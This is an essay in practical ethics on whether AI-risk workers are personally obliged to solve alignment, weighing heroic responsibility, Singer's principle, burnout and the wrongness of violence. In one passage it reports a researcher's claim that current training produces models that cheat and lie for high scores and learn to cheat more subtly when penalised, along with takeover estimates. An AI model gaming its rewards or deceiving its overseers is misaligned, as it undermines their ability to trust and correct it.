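# Whether People Who Work on AI Risk Are Personally Obliged to Solve Alignment

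## What the question asks, and of whom

Whether people who work on AI risk are personally obliged to solve alignment is a question in practical ethics. It arises for people who believe that advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity, including researchers, employees of AI companies, campaigners and writers. Others ask them why they are not working on the technical problem themselves, why some of them still take a salary from the companies that build the technology, and whether calling for a halt is enough. The general form of the challenge appears in *AI #195* (November 2026), by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz: "If you fully believed that, you would act differently."

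Taken literally, that sentence is about sincerity, because the speaker infers from someone's conduct that her belief is weak or feigned. The moral charge is instead that she holds the belief and is failing to do what it requires. Her sincerity doesn't settle whether that charge is right, since a fully sincere person may be doing less than she owes or all of it.

### Alignment, existential risk and a pause

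Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Most of the difficulty comes from that last condition. Developers correct today's models partly by having people judge the output, which works as long as people can tell good output from bad. If a model produces a plan with a hundred thousand lines of code that no employee can follow, nobody can reward the honest version and penalise the deceptive one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, and adds that those intentions may be a developer's, a user's, a community's or a whole society's. That looseness matters because anyone obliged to solve alignment needs to know what would count as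 a solution.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. In some of the irreversible scenarios, humanity survives but is permanently marginalised. Estimates of the probability vary widely. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes expert opinion as split between a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and a chance above 90%.

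A pause is a halt or deliberate slowing of frontier AI development, by one company, by several, or worldwide. It is usually partial. The best-known proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit think tank. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. AI research in general would continue, as would the use of systems already on the market, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023); the limit could be a set amount of computation per training run. A pause by one company can also be partial. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was delaying pre-training, the first and most computation-heavy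 stage of building a model, for its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Smaller-scale research continued, and dozens of engineers moved from capabilities work to safety and safeguards, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

A pause could also apply to training, release or internal use separately. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported a debate at both companies over whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), also from the Future of Life Institute and with more than 134,000 signatories, goes furthest. It calls for a prohibition with no fixed term, which would lift only once scientists broadly agreed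 that development could proceed safely and the public strongly supported it. Someone who "supports a pause" may mean any of these, and they differ in how much of the danger they would address.

### Three claims that people run together

Much of the quarrel over personal obligation comes from sliding between three statements.

- The need claim: someone must solve alignment.
- The contribution claim: I must contribute to reducing the risk.
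- The outcome claim: I must see to it that someone, if necessary I myself, solves alignment.

The need claim does not specify who must solve alignment. In the notation of deontic logic, where O stands for "it ought to be that" and S(x) for "x solves alignment", O(∃x S(x)) does not entail O(S(a)) for any particular person a. It does not even entail that a must help. Suppose an airliner's captain faints, and everyone on board will die unless somebody lands the plane. The co-pilot is fit and at the controls. A passenger in row 30 has as much to lose as anyone, but he has no duty to help with the landing, and he would most likely make things worse if he tried. His position would change if he were a pilot himself, if the co-pilot had fainted too, or if he had drugged the captain. An argument from the need claim to the contribution claim requires a similar premise about the person said to be obliged,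 in addition to facts about how bad the outcome would be.

The need claim is also conditional. Alignment is urgent if companies go on to build systems more capable than the people who supervise them, but if every developer stopped for good, nobody would have to solve it. A supporter of permanent prohibition can therefore consistently doubt the need claim and still hold that she must help reduce the risk.

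Even if the contribution claim is true of someone, the outcome claim would require more of her. Suppose a river is rising, and a town with 100 able adults needs 1,000 sandbags on the levee by midnight. If everyone helped, each adult's fair share would be 10 bags. Maria fills her 10, but 40 of her neighbours stay at home, the levee ends up 400 bags short, and the river comes over it. On the contribution claim, Maria may have done all she had to. A stricter reading would have the 60 who came make up the shortfall by filling 6 or 7 more bags each, but her duty would still be limited. On the outcome claim, filling 10 bags, or even 17, would not be enough by itself, because the levee failed. She should also have knocked on doors, rung the army and looked for a lorry, and kept going until the levee held or she had nothing left to try. Some people in the AI safety community defend a similar attitude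 called heroic responsibility, which holds that a person must see that the outcome comes about, whatever her assigned role and whoever else fails.

The two claims differ in aim as well as strength. The contribution claim is about reducing the risk, which a person can do through law, diplomacy, money or security work without addressing the technical problem. The outcome claim is specifically about solving alignment. "You must help, so why aren't you doing alignment research?" therefore assumes both that a person must help reduce the risk and that they must do so through alignment research, and each assumption needs its own defence.

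### Kinds of duty

Even a well-supported "you should" may be a recommendation rather than a requirement. Philosophers call acts that are morally good but not required supererogatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) traces the modern discussion to J. O. Urmson, who in 1958 gave the example of a soldier who throws himself on an exploding grenade to save others. His act is admirable, but his comrades do no wrong by staying where they are. One definition the entry considers is "good to do but not wrong not to do". It uses "wrong" rather than "bad" because leaving such an act undone can lead to something very bad. Similarly, human extinction from AI would be a catastrophe, but it does not follow that each person who failed to prevent it acted wrongly.

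Some people deny that any act goes beyond duty. Luther and Calvin held that even martyrdom is strictly a duty, and that no human being, saints included, ever does all that duty requires. Someone who argues that stakes this high make everything useful compulsory has adopted a secular version of their view. Everyone then always falls short, so "you have not done your duty" applies to the exhausted as much as to the idle. A milder option is to keep the outcome claim as an ideal to aim for but drop it as a standard for blame. This could work because duties presuppose that people can in general act on them, while ideals, according to the encyclopedia, are exempt from the strict condition that "ought" implies "can".

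Some duties are perfect and others imperfect. Repaying 500 euros on Friday is a perfect duty because the creditor, the sum and the day are fixed. Helping people in need is an imperfect duty, which requires a person to promote an end but leaves her latitude over how and how much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two kinds bind equally, although many readers take "imperfect" to mean weak. They differ only in how far the conditions for fulfilling them are fixed or left to choice. If reducing AI risk is an imperfect duty, a person may choose campaigning over research, or give it some years and not others, but she may not claim to adopt the end and then never do anything for it.

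A duty to help also differs from a duty not to contribute to harm. A passer-by who sees a man drowning in a canal ought to throw him a rope. The builder who sold the man a boat with a rotten hull is responsible for his part in the harm, and he can't discharge that responsibility by rescuing other people. In most moral traditions, the duty not to harm is stricter, and personal sacrifice is less of an excuse for failing to meet it. The distinction is harder to apply when thousands of people each add a little to a harm that none of them could cause alone. A person's moral responsibility in such cases is usually called complicity.

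Finally, some duties come with a role. Any swimmer on a beach may have some duty to a drowning child, but the lifeguard's is stronger because she took the job, has the training, and is the reason other parents stopped watching. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic made a similar claim about themselves. In a letter quoted by The Hill, they argued that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable to the public. They also complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. A role can therefore create conflicting duties, since the job that gives an employee the knowledge to warn the public also requires her to keep her employer's secrets.

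### Five positions

Someone who is asked "why aren't you solving it?" may be in any of at least five positions, and the distinctions apply differently to each.

A capabilities employee works to make models more able. For this person, the duty not to contribute to harm matters more than the charge of not helping enough, and it puts the job itself in doubt, whatever the employee gives to charity or signs at the weekend. The standard reply is replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if this person did not. A Down To Earth overview of the 2026 resignations predicts that companies will simply replace staff who quit over safety. Whether being replaceable excuses anyone is a separate question. Some of the people concerned are visibly uneasy. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that he used to wish big training gains were easier to find, and that he now rather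 wished they were harder.

A safety employee has taken on the problem as a job, so the duties of that role matter most. Like the lifeguard in the comparison, she has colleagues and a public who may relax because she is there. The duty not to harm also applies to her, because safety work may allow a company to release a model it would otherwise hold back. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee quoted in The Irish Times in September 2026, asked people inside the companies whether they should leave and how they should use their leverage if they stay.

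Outside researchers, at universities or non-profit institutes, don't build frontier models and owe no loyalty to the companies that do. For them, the main questions are whether work on AI risk is a duty or a praiseworthy extra and, if it is a duty, whether it is perfect or imperfect. A machine-learning professor with the right skills may have to do something about the risk, but it is much less clear that she must drop her field for it. Her duty not to harm still applies, because her published results can speed up capabilities, but it is weaker than for people who build frontier models.

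Campaigners try to change what companies and governments do. One example is Connor Leahy, US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation. Campaigners can fully accept the contribution claim and reject the outcome claim, on the grounds that an imperfect duty leaves them latitude in how they fulfil it. Their role obliges them more to be accurate with supporters and legislators than to produce laboratory results.

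The last of the five is the commentator, who writes or speaks about the risk and often has neither technical training nor a job that bears on it. He has only the duties that everyone has, plus any that come from having an audience. Of the five, he is the most like the passenger in row 30. But if he tells his readers that everyone who understands the danger must work on it full time, then by his own argument he must do so too.

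People move between these places, sometimes within a week, as the engineers whom Anthropic reassigned in 2026 did. Their obligations move with them.

### How the expected answer changed

In the 2000s and early 2010s, few people took the risk seriously. Several of those who did expected to address it themselves by building a safe AI with a small team before anyone else built a dangerous one, so the outcome claim came close to describing their job. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the worry to more readers, but the usual advice to those who were convinced was still to do the research or fund it.

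The March 2023 pause letter addressed companies and governments. More than 31,000 people signed it, and signing required no technical talent. That year the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publicly ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which made it harder to treat the concern as one held only by people outside the industry.

From 2024 people inside the companies began to take up the question, with the employees' letter on confidentiality and a first run of departures from OpenAI. In February 2026 safety researchers publicly left both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week, according to Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,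 OpenAI, and Meta*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) observed that co-founders and chief scientists were now championing a cause that had belonged to sceptics and academics. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Earlier leavers had given similar warnings, but this time key staff who were still in their jobs publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, identified as new. The question "Why are you still there?" now applied to employees who agreed with its premise and kept working at the companies.

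## The argument that someone must take responsibility for the whole outcome

The best-known defence of the outcome claim comes from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published online in instalments from 2010 to 2015. In one chapter, Harry explains to Hermione what he calls heroic responsibility. He thinks it is a mistake for pupils to treat a problem as the teacher's once they have reported it. If Hermione tells Professor McGonagall and things go badly anyway, he says, the fault is still Hermione's. It is no excuse that she followed the rules, that someone else was in charge, or even that she tried her best.

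Readers carried the idea into discussions of AI risk, where it has had critics as well as admirers. Posts filed under the AI Alignment Forum's *Heroic Responsibility* tag include one called "Notes on Resolve" and another called "Against responsibility". Applied to AI, the argument runs like this:

- If alignment fails, everyone may die or permanently lose control of the future.
- No institution is reliably handling the problem.
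- Doing one's assigned job does not excuse a person if the outcome is bad.
- Therefore I must see to it that the problem gets solved.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises as stated. The claims about the stakes and the institutions describe the world, and the claim about roles only rules out a defence. But a person needs a defence only if she owed something, and none of the premises establishes that she did. The argument needs a further principle, something like "whoever knows of a catastrophe that nobody is reliably preventing must see that it is prevented". It depends almost entirely on that principle, which Harry asserts without arguing for it.

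The premise about roles is often true, which makes the gap easy to miss. Suppose a junior inspector finds a crack in a road bridge and files the report that her job requires, but her manager has already left for the day. If she goes home too and the bridge falls the next day, most people would say that she did wrong, since one call to the police would have closed the road. The point of her job was to keep people off a dangerous bridge. Now suppose that she does call the police, then calls the highways agency, and then parks her own car across the lane. A lorry driver steers round it and dies. Under Harry's rule the death is still her fault, while an inspector in the next county who made one call and got a quick answer is blameless, although she did much less.

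High stakes don't show that anyone must take responsibility for the whole outcome either. Suppose the world population is 8 billion and a year of someone's work lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. In expectation this saves 8,000 lives, which is a very strong reason to do the work. Half the reduction would save 4,000, and a tenth would save 800. The value is proportional to the reduction in risk, so work that falls short of a full solution still counts. High stakes therefore support the claim that people must contribute, possibly a demanding form of it.

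A defender could answer that heroic responsibility was always meant to guide one's own actions, not to pass judgement on people. Before acting, a person asks herself what she would do if nobody after her were going to catch the problem. That question prompts the inspector to telephone, and it helps in meetings where each person assumes that somebody else has already made the call. This version is much easier to defend, but a habit of mind that a person adopts for herself gives her no grounds for telling a campaigner that he has failed in his duty because alignment remains unsolved.

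### Whether anyone is handling it

The most quoted statement of the premise about institutions is Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment", published in March 2023. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work humans do.) He estimated that about 300 people in the world were researching alignment, compared with perhaps 100,000 researching machine-learning capabilities. By his count, OpenAI had about seven people working on scalable alignment, which means methods that keep working once models become more capable than their supervisors. He was also unimpressed by much of the existing alignment research. He thought some of it was theory with little connection to real models, and some of it was techniques that he expected to fail on systems more capable than people.

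Aschenbrenner concluded that outsiders were wrong to assume a serious effort was under way. But he thought the problem was solvable and that able machine-learning researchers could make a large difference if they took it up, so the essay works mainly as a recruiting pitch.

The count has changed since then. Stephen McAleese estimated that there were about 300 full-time technical safety researchers in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, with around 500 more people in governance and other non-technical work. David Africa's *Heroism in AI Safety* (November 2026) still referred, with some irony, to "a thousandish brave souls". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, published the same month, described the non-profits that worry most about existential risk as a small world. All such totals depend on who qualifies. For example, an engineer who trains a chatbot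 to refuse questions about nerve agents may or may not count as working on alignment.

This doubling makes "hardly anyone is working on this" a weaker reason for a given person to drop everything than it was in 2023. Suppose that progress grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, P = k ln n, a simple way of modelling diminishing returns. One more person then adds about k/n, which is k/300 when there are 300 researchers and k/600 when there are 600. On this model, a new researcher now contributes half as much as when Aschenbrenner wrote, which is still a lot if the stakes are extinction.

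The claim that no institution is reliably handling alignment has held up better. For a time, OpenAI did roughly what Aschenbrenner had asked for. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team, which he joined, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024.

The technical picture isn't reassuring either. Paul Christiano co-invented the now standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he argued in lectures that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). The careers charity 80,000 Hours reposted the lectures with a summary. When developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly.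 He thinks none of the available fixes is reliable yet, and that if people built AI as fast and as carelessly as they could, the chance of a takeover would be about 50%. His organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is working on a theoretical backup in case today's methods fail completely.

In *The Curve Bends You*, an account of a conference in the autumn of 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the AI companies plan to fix the everyday faults of current models and then have those models work out how to align their successors. He calls this close to the worst possible plan, and adds that the companies fear things are moving too fast for even the first step.

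Outsiders can't easily check how far AI is speeding up an AI company's own research. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had four researchers at Anthropic for 11 weeks to judge this. METR published its report on 5 November 2026, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. As Mother Jones points out, the companies decide how much access METR gets.

The premise about institutions looks true, or at least well supported, even though the headcount that once illustrated it is out of date. Its implications for an individual are less clear than they were. An eighth person would obviously help seven people working on a problem, but a thousand people working without a method they trust may need more time or better access to the models more than they need another colleague.

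### The record of people who acted on the argument

Yudkowsky's institute was an early test of the argument. He and others founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for years it pursued a plan for a small team to work out the theory of what he called Friendly AI and build a safe AI before anyone else. The finished system would then protect the world from later rivals. This plan follows naturally from the argument, because if nobody else can be trusted with the problem and the first superintelligence determines the whole outcome, the responsible person has to build it first. The institute never came close to building such a system, and it later turned to advocacy.

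Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about these questions since the early days of the community, thinks the plan still did harm. He says he warned Yudkowsky at the time that it was very unlikely to succeed and would probably backfire. He thinks it helped inspire the founding of DeepMind and, through DeepMind, the companies that are now racing. He also criticizes the attitude of heroic responsibility, or something equivalent to it, more broadly. He argues that several companies are pushing humanity through a transition it never agreed to, and the leaders of each can say they are justified because they are trying to save the world.

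Some independent evidence supports the historical part. DeepMind's founders got to know Peter Thiel, one of their first big investors, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was needling a critic, so his account deserves somewhat less weight, but Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also traces his founding of OpenAI to the same body of writing about AI doom. The later companies repeat the pattern. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google, which had bought DeepMind, to control the technology. In 2021 a group that had left OpenAI, dissatisfied with how it handled safety, founded Anthropic.

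Suppose that five groups are each considering whether to start a company to build advanced AI safely, and that doing so would in fact make things worse. Each group is sensible and has only a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it should go ahead. If the groups judge independently and each acts on its own conclusion, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With ten groups it is 89%. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning parties can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everybody. Heroic responsibility makes the curse worse, because a group that accepts it will discount what the others decided, on the grounds that someone else being in charge is no excuse.

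Wei Dai proposes relying on institutions that limit the damage any one person can do, such as boards, courts and rules of consent. He objects that heroic responsibility weakens these institutions. If a board fires a chief executive who believes it is obstructing a mission to save the world, the doctrine seems to oblige him to fight back, as Altman did in November 2023. Critics can hardly complain that he broke a norm if they think norms should give way when the job has to get done.

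One answer from people who like the idea of taking responsibility is that the board fight needs no special explanation. Founders of ordinary companies also resist when their boards try to remove them, and they would do so even if nobody had written about Harry and Hermione.

Another answer is that seeking power and taking responsibility are different motives, which show in different behaviour. A person who wants responsibility for a problem keeps working on it after others have given up. She turns down money and prestige that would take her away from it, and would rather lose influence than do something dishonest. A person who wants power changes causes when the fashion changes, because she was attached to the reward. The people who defend this distinction cite James Watt, who improved the steam engine in relative obscurity and did more to shape the modern world than most ministers of his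 day. They also cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Petrov had enormous influence for a few minutes, but only over one narrow thing. A billionaire can use his money for almost any purpose, so many people have a reason to flatter or manipulate him, and his judgement suffers. On this view, a responsible person looks for a specific thing to look after and is wary of general-purpose power. She would also see that the head of an AI company has less control than it appears. If he came to think that the company was bad for the world, he could spend years trying to redirect it, or he could leave and be replaced.

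Wei Dai asks how anyone can tell the two motives apart, and whether the difference matters if power corrupts most people whatever they intended. He also observes that Yudkowsky, who came up with the idea, was the original proponent of building an AI to take over the world and make it safe. If Yudkowsky misapplied his own principle, it seems optimistic to expect others to do better. A defender can say that building AI wasn't an obvious way to gain wealth and status in the 2000s, so the early plan was not a bid for power in the way that founding a company is today. This is a fair defence of Yudkowsky's motives, but it doesn't help the plan much, because the arithmetic of the five groups is the same even if all of them are sincere.

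Wei Dai's position has a weak point, however. He also holds that founders such as Altman and Elon Musk wanted power and status and used saving the world as a cover. If so, the idea was more an excuse than a motive, and they might well have founded their companies with some other justification. The record doesn't show how much the idea caused, but it does give a reason to reject the principle that the argument needs. If everyone who believes that nobody is preventing the catastrophe must make sure it is prevented, then the duty falls on confident people with bad judgement as much as on anyone else, and in this field some of them had access to billions of dollars.

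### What the belief does to the people who hold it

Most people who feel responsible for the whole outcome will never run a company, and for them the danger is more private. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, describes it from experience in *Coming out of the trance of overresponsibility*. She writes that she easily slips into feeling that saving the world is her job and that she would manage it if she held on tighter. She calls this feeling "a delusion of omnipotence", though it passes for compassion and duty. It appeals to her because it implies that victory is within reach, but it also makes each day without victory look like her own failure. She suspects that the same mechanism makes other people bitter about problems they had no part in causing, and even hateful towards victims, because they feel they ought to have a solution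 and don't.

Elmore's confession implies that blaming herself for not stopping superintelligence rests on a false belief that she could have stopped it. Stopping it depends on a great many people acting well, and even the people building the technology don't control everyone's fate. This argument is a version of the principle that "ought" implies "can". It works against the outcome claim but not the contribution claim, as Elmore's continued campaigning shows. She replaces overresponsibility with "the next right action", done because she wants to protect people and without expecting a finish line. This gives up more than her argument requires, because a person can accept that she never controlled the outcome and still think that she owes some part of the work, whether or not she feels like doing it.

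Africa emphasizes the excitement, whereas Elmore writes mostly about guilt. He starts with Timothy Treadwell, who lived among wild bears for 13 years and refused to carry bear spray, until one ate him. Africa thinks people in AI safety have learned the lesson about bears thoroughly, and that those who come to see themselves as standing in the path of an indifferent predator fall into a pattern he calls heroism. His example is a researcher who is still working on a set of safety tests at two in the morning because she believes nobody will catch what she misses. He also describes mania and the intoxication of belonging to the few who know.

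According to Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, had gone on sick leave with stress. A former employee told the Financial Times that believing you work on the most important problem in the world can make for a very stressful and sometimes toxic workplace. SBS's *AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박"…안전 우려에 떠나는 연구원들*, drawing on the same report, cites a Google DeepMind employee who said making AI safer felt like an impossible task. The employee said that many people were confused and were leaving or taking sick leave, partly because they felt they were losing control and partly because they felt they were making something harmful.

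This testimony comes from only a few people, so it can't show how common burnout is in the field or whether it is worse than in other jobs with hard deadlines. It also mixes several causes. The institute's staff complained of tight testing schedules as well as dread, and a DeepMind employee who thinks her product is harmful has a different problem from a tester who thinks everything depends on her. A useful survey would have to ask people how responsible they feel for the outcome and how exhausted they are, then check whether the two are correlated after controlling for working hours.

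Good evidence of burnout wouldn't by itself refute the argument, because a belief that makes people miserable can still be true. But the evidence would count against heroic responsibility as a rule to live by. The tester who works until two every night makes more mistakes in the tests she thinks nobody else will check, and if she goes on sick leave, the institute loses her experience just when new models arrive. A person who cared only about the outcome would have to take this into account, and would probably end up keeping regular hours and training a deputy.

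### Whether the problem can be one person's job

In the 2022 post "We're Already in AI Takeoff", the rationality teacher who writes as Valentine made a more radical objection. He argued that large systems of ideas and institutions already behave somewhat like superhuman agents that nobody controls, that they shape what people want and believe, and that they produce the race to build AI, among other things. On this view, an individual who takes on the whole problem is working at the wrong scale, like a single white blood cell trying to cure the patient. Her strenuous effort may even benefit these systems, since frightened, certain people are easy to recruit.

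One reply is that these systems consist of people, and that they change when some of those people act differently. Petrov worked inside a vast, impersonal system, and his judgement that night mattered. But nobody had given him the job of preventing nuclear war. He had a particular alarm to assess, and he took responsibility for getting that right. His example shows that individuals can matter a great deal to a collective outcome, but it doesn't show that the outcome can be any individual's job.

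*path to victory*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a position in between. It accepts that some people are willing and able to take on heroic responsibility, but suspects that very few people or groups can take it for the whole problem. It also thinks that central coordination won't happen and would probably make things worse if it did, so the work has to be decentralised and allow for differences in commitment and ability.

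This is a sensible description of how a movement might divide its labour, but it concedes that the outcome claim isn't true of people in general. If the few who take responsibility select themselves, the selection will favour people who are sure of their own judgement, and the unilateralist's curse returns. To avoid that, other people would need a say in who takes charge of what. The person in charge would then answer to others, which is very close to having a role.

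### Why the argument does not license harming people

If nothing excuses failure, it can seem that everything is permitted. Opponents sometimes taunt people who warn about AI by asking why they aren't trying to kill AI researchers if they really think those researchers are about to kill everyone. The question stopped being hypothetical on 10 April 2026, when Sam Altman's home was attacked. Some members of the public who dislike AI celebrated the attack, but people in the AI safety movement condemned it. PauseAI said in a statement quoted by Transformer that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for".

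Inferring "anything goes" from "no excuses" is a mistake in logic, because taking away a person's excuses for not acting doesn't give her new permissions. Philosophers often use the case of a surgeon with five dying patients, each of whom needs a different organ. Even if her duty to save them is so strong that being tired would be no excuse, she may not kill a healthy visitor for organs, because the duty not to harm limits what she may do to rescue people.

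Many philosophers think that the ban on harming the innocent gives way when enough is at stake, so it might hold when five lives are at stake but not when 8 billion are. But even they would permit the harm only if it would prevent the catastrophe and nothing milder would. An attack on an executive fails this test. His company would still have its models, its money and several thousand employees, and it would have a new chief executive within days. Its competitors would carry on. Governments that had begun to listen to people worried about AI would have a reason to treat those people as a threat.

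Yudkowsky has argued along these lines in the essay usually known as "Death with Dignity", posted on 1 April 2022. He declared that humanity was not going to solve alignment and proposed that people aim to die with more dignity, which he measured in the log odds of survival. Doubling the odds earns one bit, so raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth about one bit, as is raising it from a third to a half, which moves the odds from 1:2 to 1:1. Unlike Harry's rule, this scale gives people credit for improving humanity's chances even if everyone dies.

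He expected some readers to respond to hopelessness by doing something desperate. He wrote that he is fairly safe to be near while the world is ending, because he would do something extreme and unethical only if it would really save the world, and in real life no such act would. He also warned that people convince themselves otherwise by assuming whatever has to be true for the plan to work and then acting as though it were. A violent plan that needs four independent lucky breaks, each with a 30% chance, would succeed less than 1% of the time but hurt its victims whether or not it succeeded.

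People also have reason to distrust their own calculations about whether violence is justified. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky described humans as running on "corrupted hardware" because evolution has left them prone to find sincere moral reasons for grabbing power or hurting rivals. Someone who finds an excellent argument for violence should therefore take it as a sign that her reasoning has gone wrong. Many people in history have felt certain that a killing would save the world, and a rule that let each of them act on that certainty would lead to many murders, whether or not any of them was right.

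Critics often cite Yudkowsky's 2023 Time article, in which he said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike to enforce an international ban on training powerful AI. Even if this is reckless, he was proposing how governments should enforce an agreement, not giving private individuals permission to attack anyone.

Transformer partly blames the April attack on the order in which the movement did its work. A small technical community raised the alarm about extinction before it had built a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into politics, so an attack of this kind may have been foreseeable. If that is right, people who spread the warning take on a duty to give those they frighten something lawful and useful to do. That duty has little to do with solving alignment.

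## What ability and knowledge can oblige a person to do

The argument for heroic responsibility lacked a principle connecting the danger to the person who is supposed to act on it. Moral philosophy has a more modest one, which many people accept as soon as they hear it. The philosopher Peter Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued from the case of nine million refugees from East Bengal:

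- Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
- If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.
- People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving away money that they would otherwise spend on things like new clothes.
- Therefore they ought to give it, and they act wrongly if they don't.

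The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Singer supports it with the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Any passer-by ought to pull the child out, even if it means getting muddy clothes. He also offers a moderate version of the premise, on which people must prevent something very bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He thinks the original, stronger version is correct, but gives the moderate one because he thinks nobody could reasonably deny it.

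Ines, an imaginary engineer, forecasts demand for a supermarket chain. She knows the mathematics and programming needed for alignment research, and a safety institute has offered her a job at two-thirds of her current salary.

The first premise carries over easily, since anyone who thinks starvation is bad will think the same of extinction. It is harder to say that Ines can prevent the harm. On Singer's figures, keeping the refugees alive for a year would have cost £464 million, or about £52 each, so £5 would have kept one person alive for about five weeks whatever anyone else gave. Partial progress on alignment doesn't save a proportional share of people if a misaligned system takes over anyway. Ines can only make that outcome less likely, so the premise has to cover reducing the chance of something very bad as well as preventing it outright. That extension seems fair, since the passer-by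 should throw the child a rope even if it has only a one-in-three chance of reaching him.

The two versions differ on what Ines may refuse to give up. She would lose a third of her salary, which she may spend mostly on clothes and holidays, but she would also lose work she is good at and colleagues she likes, and she might have to leave the city where her children go to school. Singer let his readers decide for themselves what counts as morally significant. After the philosopher John Arthur criticised this, Singer conceded in a postscript that the moderate version makes the duty too easy to avoid. Under that version, a person who thinks her vocation matters morally can turn the job down. The strong version requires her to take it if her effect on the risk is worth more than what she loses.

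Singer's principle also doesn't specify how to prevent the harm. He wrote that people who think famine relief only postpones starvation should support population control instead. If the principle applies to Ines, she is obliged to reduce the risk in whatever way she does best, and alignment research is one option.

### What counts as being able

Singer restricts his principle to what is "in our power", so it assumes that "ought" implies "can". But "can" has more than one sense. Suppose a child is trapped in a bank vault with an hour of air left. A customer outside is physically able to enter the six-digit code that opens it, but she doesn't know the code. Most people would say that she can't open the vault in the sense that matters for duty. She can and should ring the manager, look for a drill and try some likely numbers.

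Alignment at the end of 2026 is in much the same state. A solution may not exist, and if one does, somebody could presumably type it out, but nobody knows what to type. Ines can work on the problem, but neither she nor anyone else can simply decide to solve it. The outcome claim therefore fails as a duty, at least for now. A defender could reinterpret it as a duty to try everything, but it would then be a claim about effort and would need some account of how much effort a person owes.

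Inability is also a weaker excuse when there is time to do something about it. A man who can't swim has no duty to dive in after the child today, but if he has been the caretaker of a deep pond for three years, someone could fairly ask why he never learned. A person who would need two years of training can't help in a crisis six months away but might help in one five years away. What she can do therefore depends partly on how soon she expects dangerous systems, and partly on ordinary things like savings, health and visas. Before any duty to change careers, she has a less demanding duty to find out whether she is suited to the work. Ines can't tell whether she has any talent for the research without trying it, but she could learn something by spending a month of evenings on a trial project, and even Singer's moderate version supports requiring that much.

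Knowledge matters because a person can hardly be obliged to respond to a danger she has no reason to suspect. Singer observed that people could not plead ignorance of the suffering in Bengal because it had been publicized. People who work on AI risk cannot plead ignorance either, since they are the ones giving the warnings.

### How much morality can ask

Singer accepts that his principle is very demanding. He says it implies that people ought to be "working full time" to relieve great suffering, with allowances for things like exhaustion that would make them less effective. Applied to AI, the principle would require Ines to devote her career to the problem, then her weekends, then her savings. The usual objection is that a moral theory with this consequence must be mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, philosophers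 generally agree that ordinary morality doesn't require severe sacrifice. Its example is a physician in an epidemic, who need not treat patients if protective drugs and equipment are unavailable.

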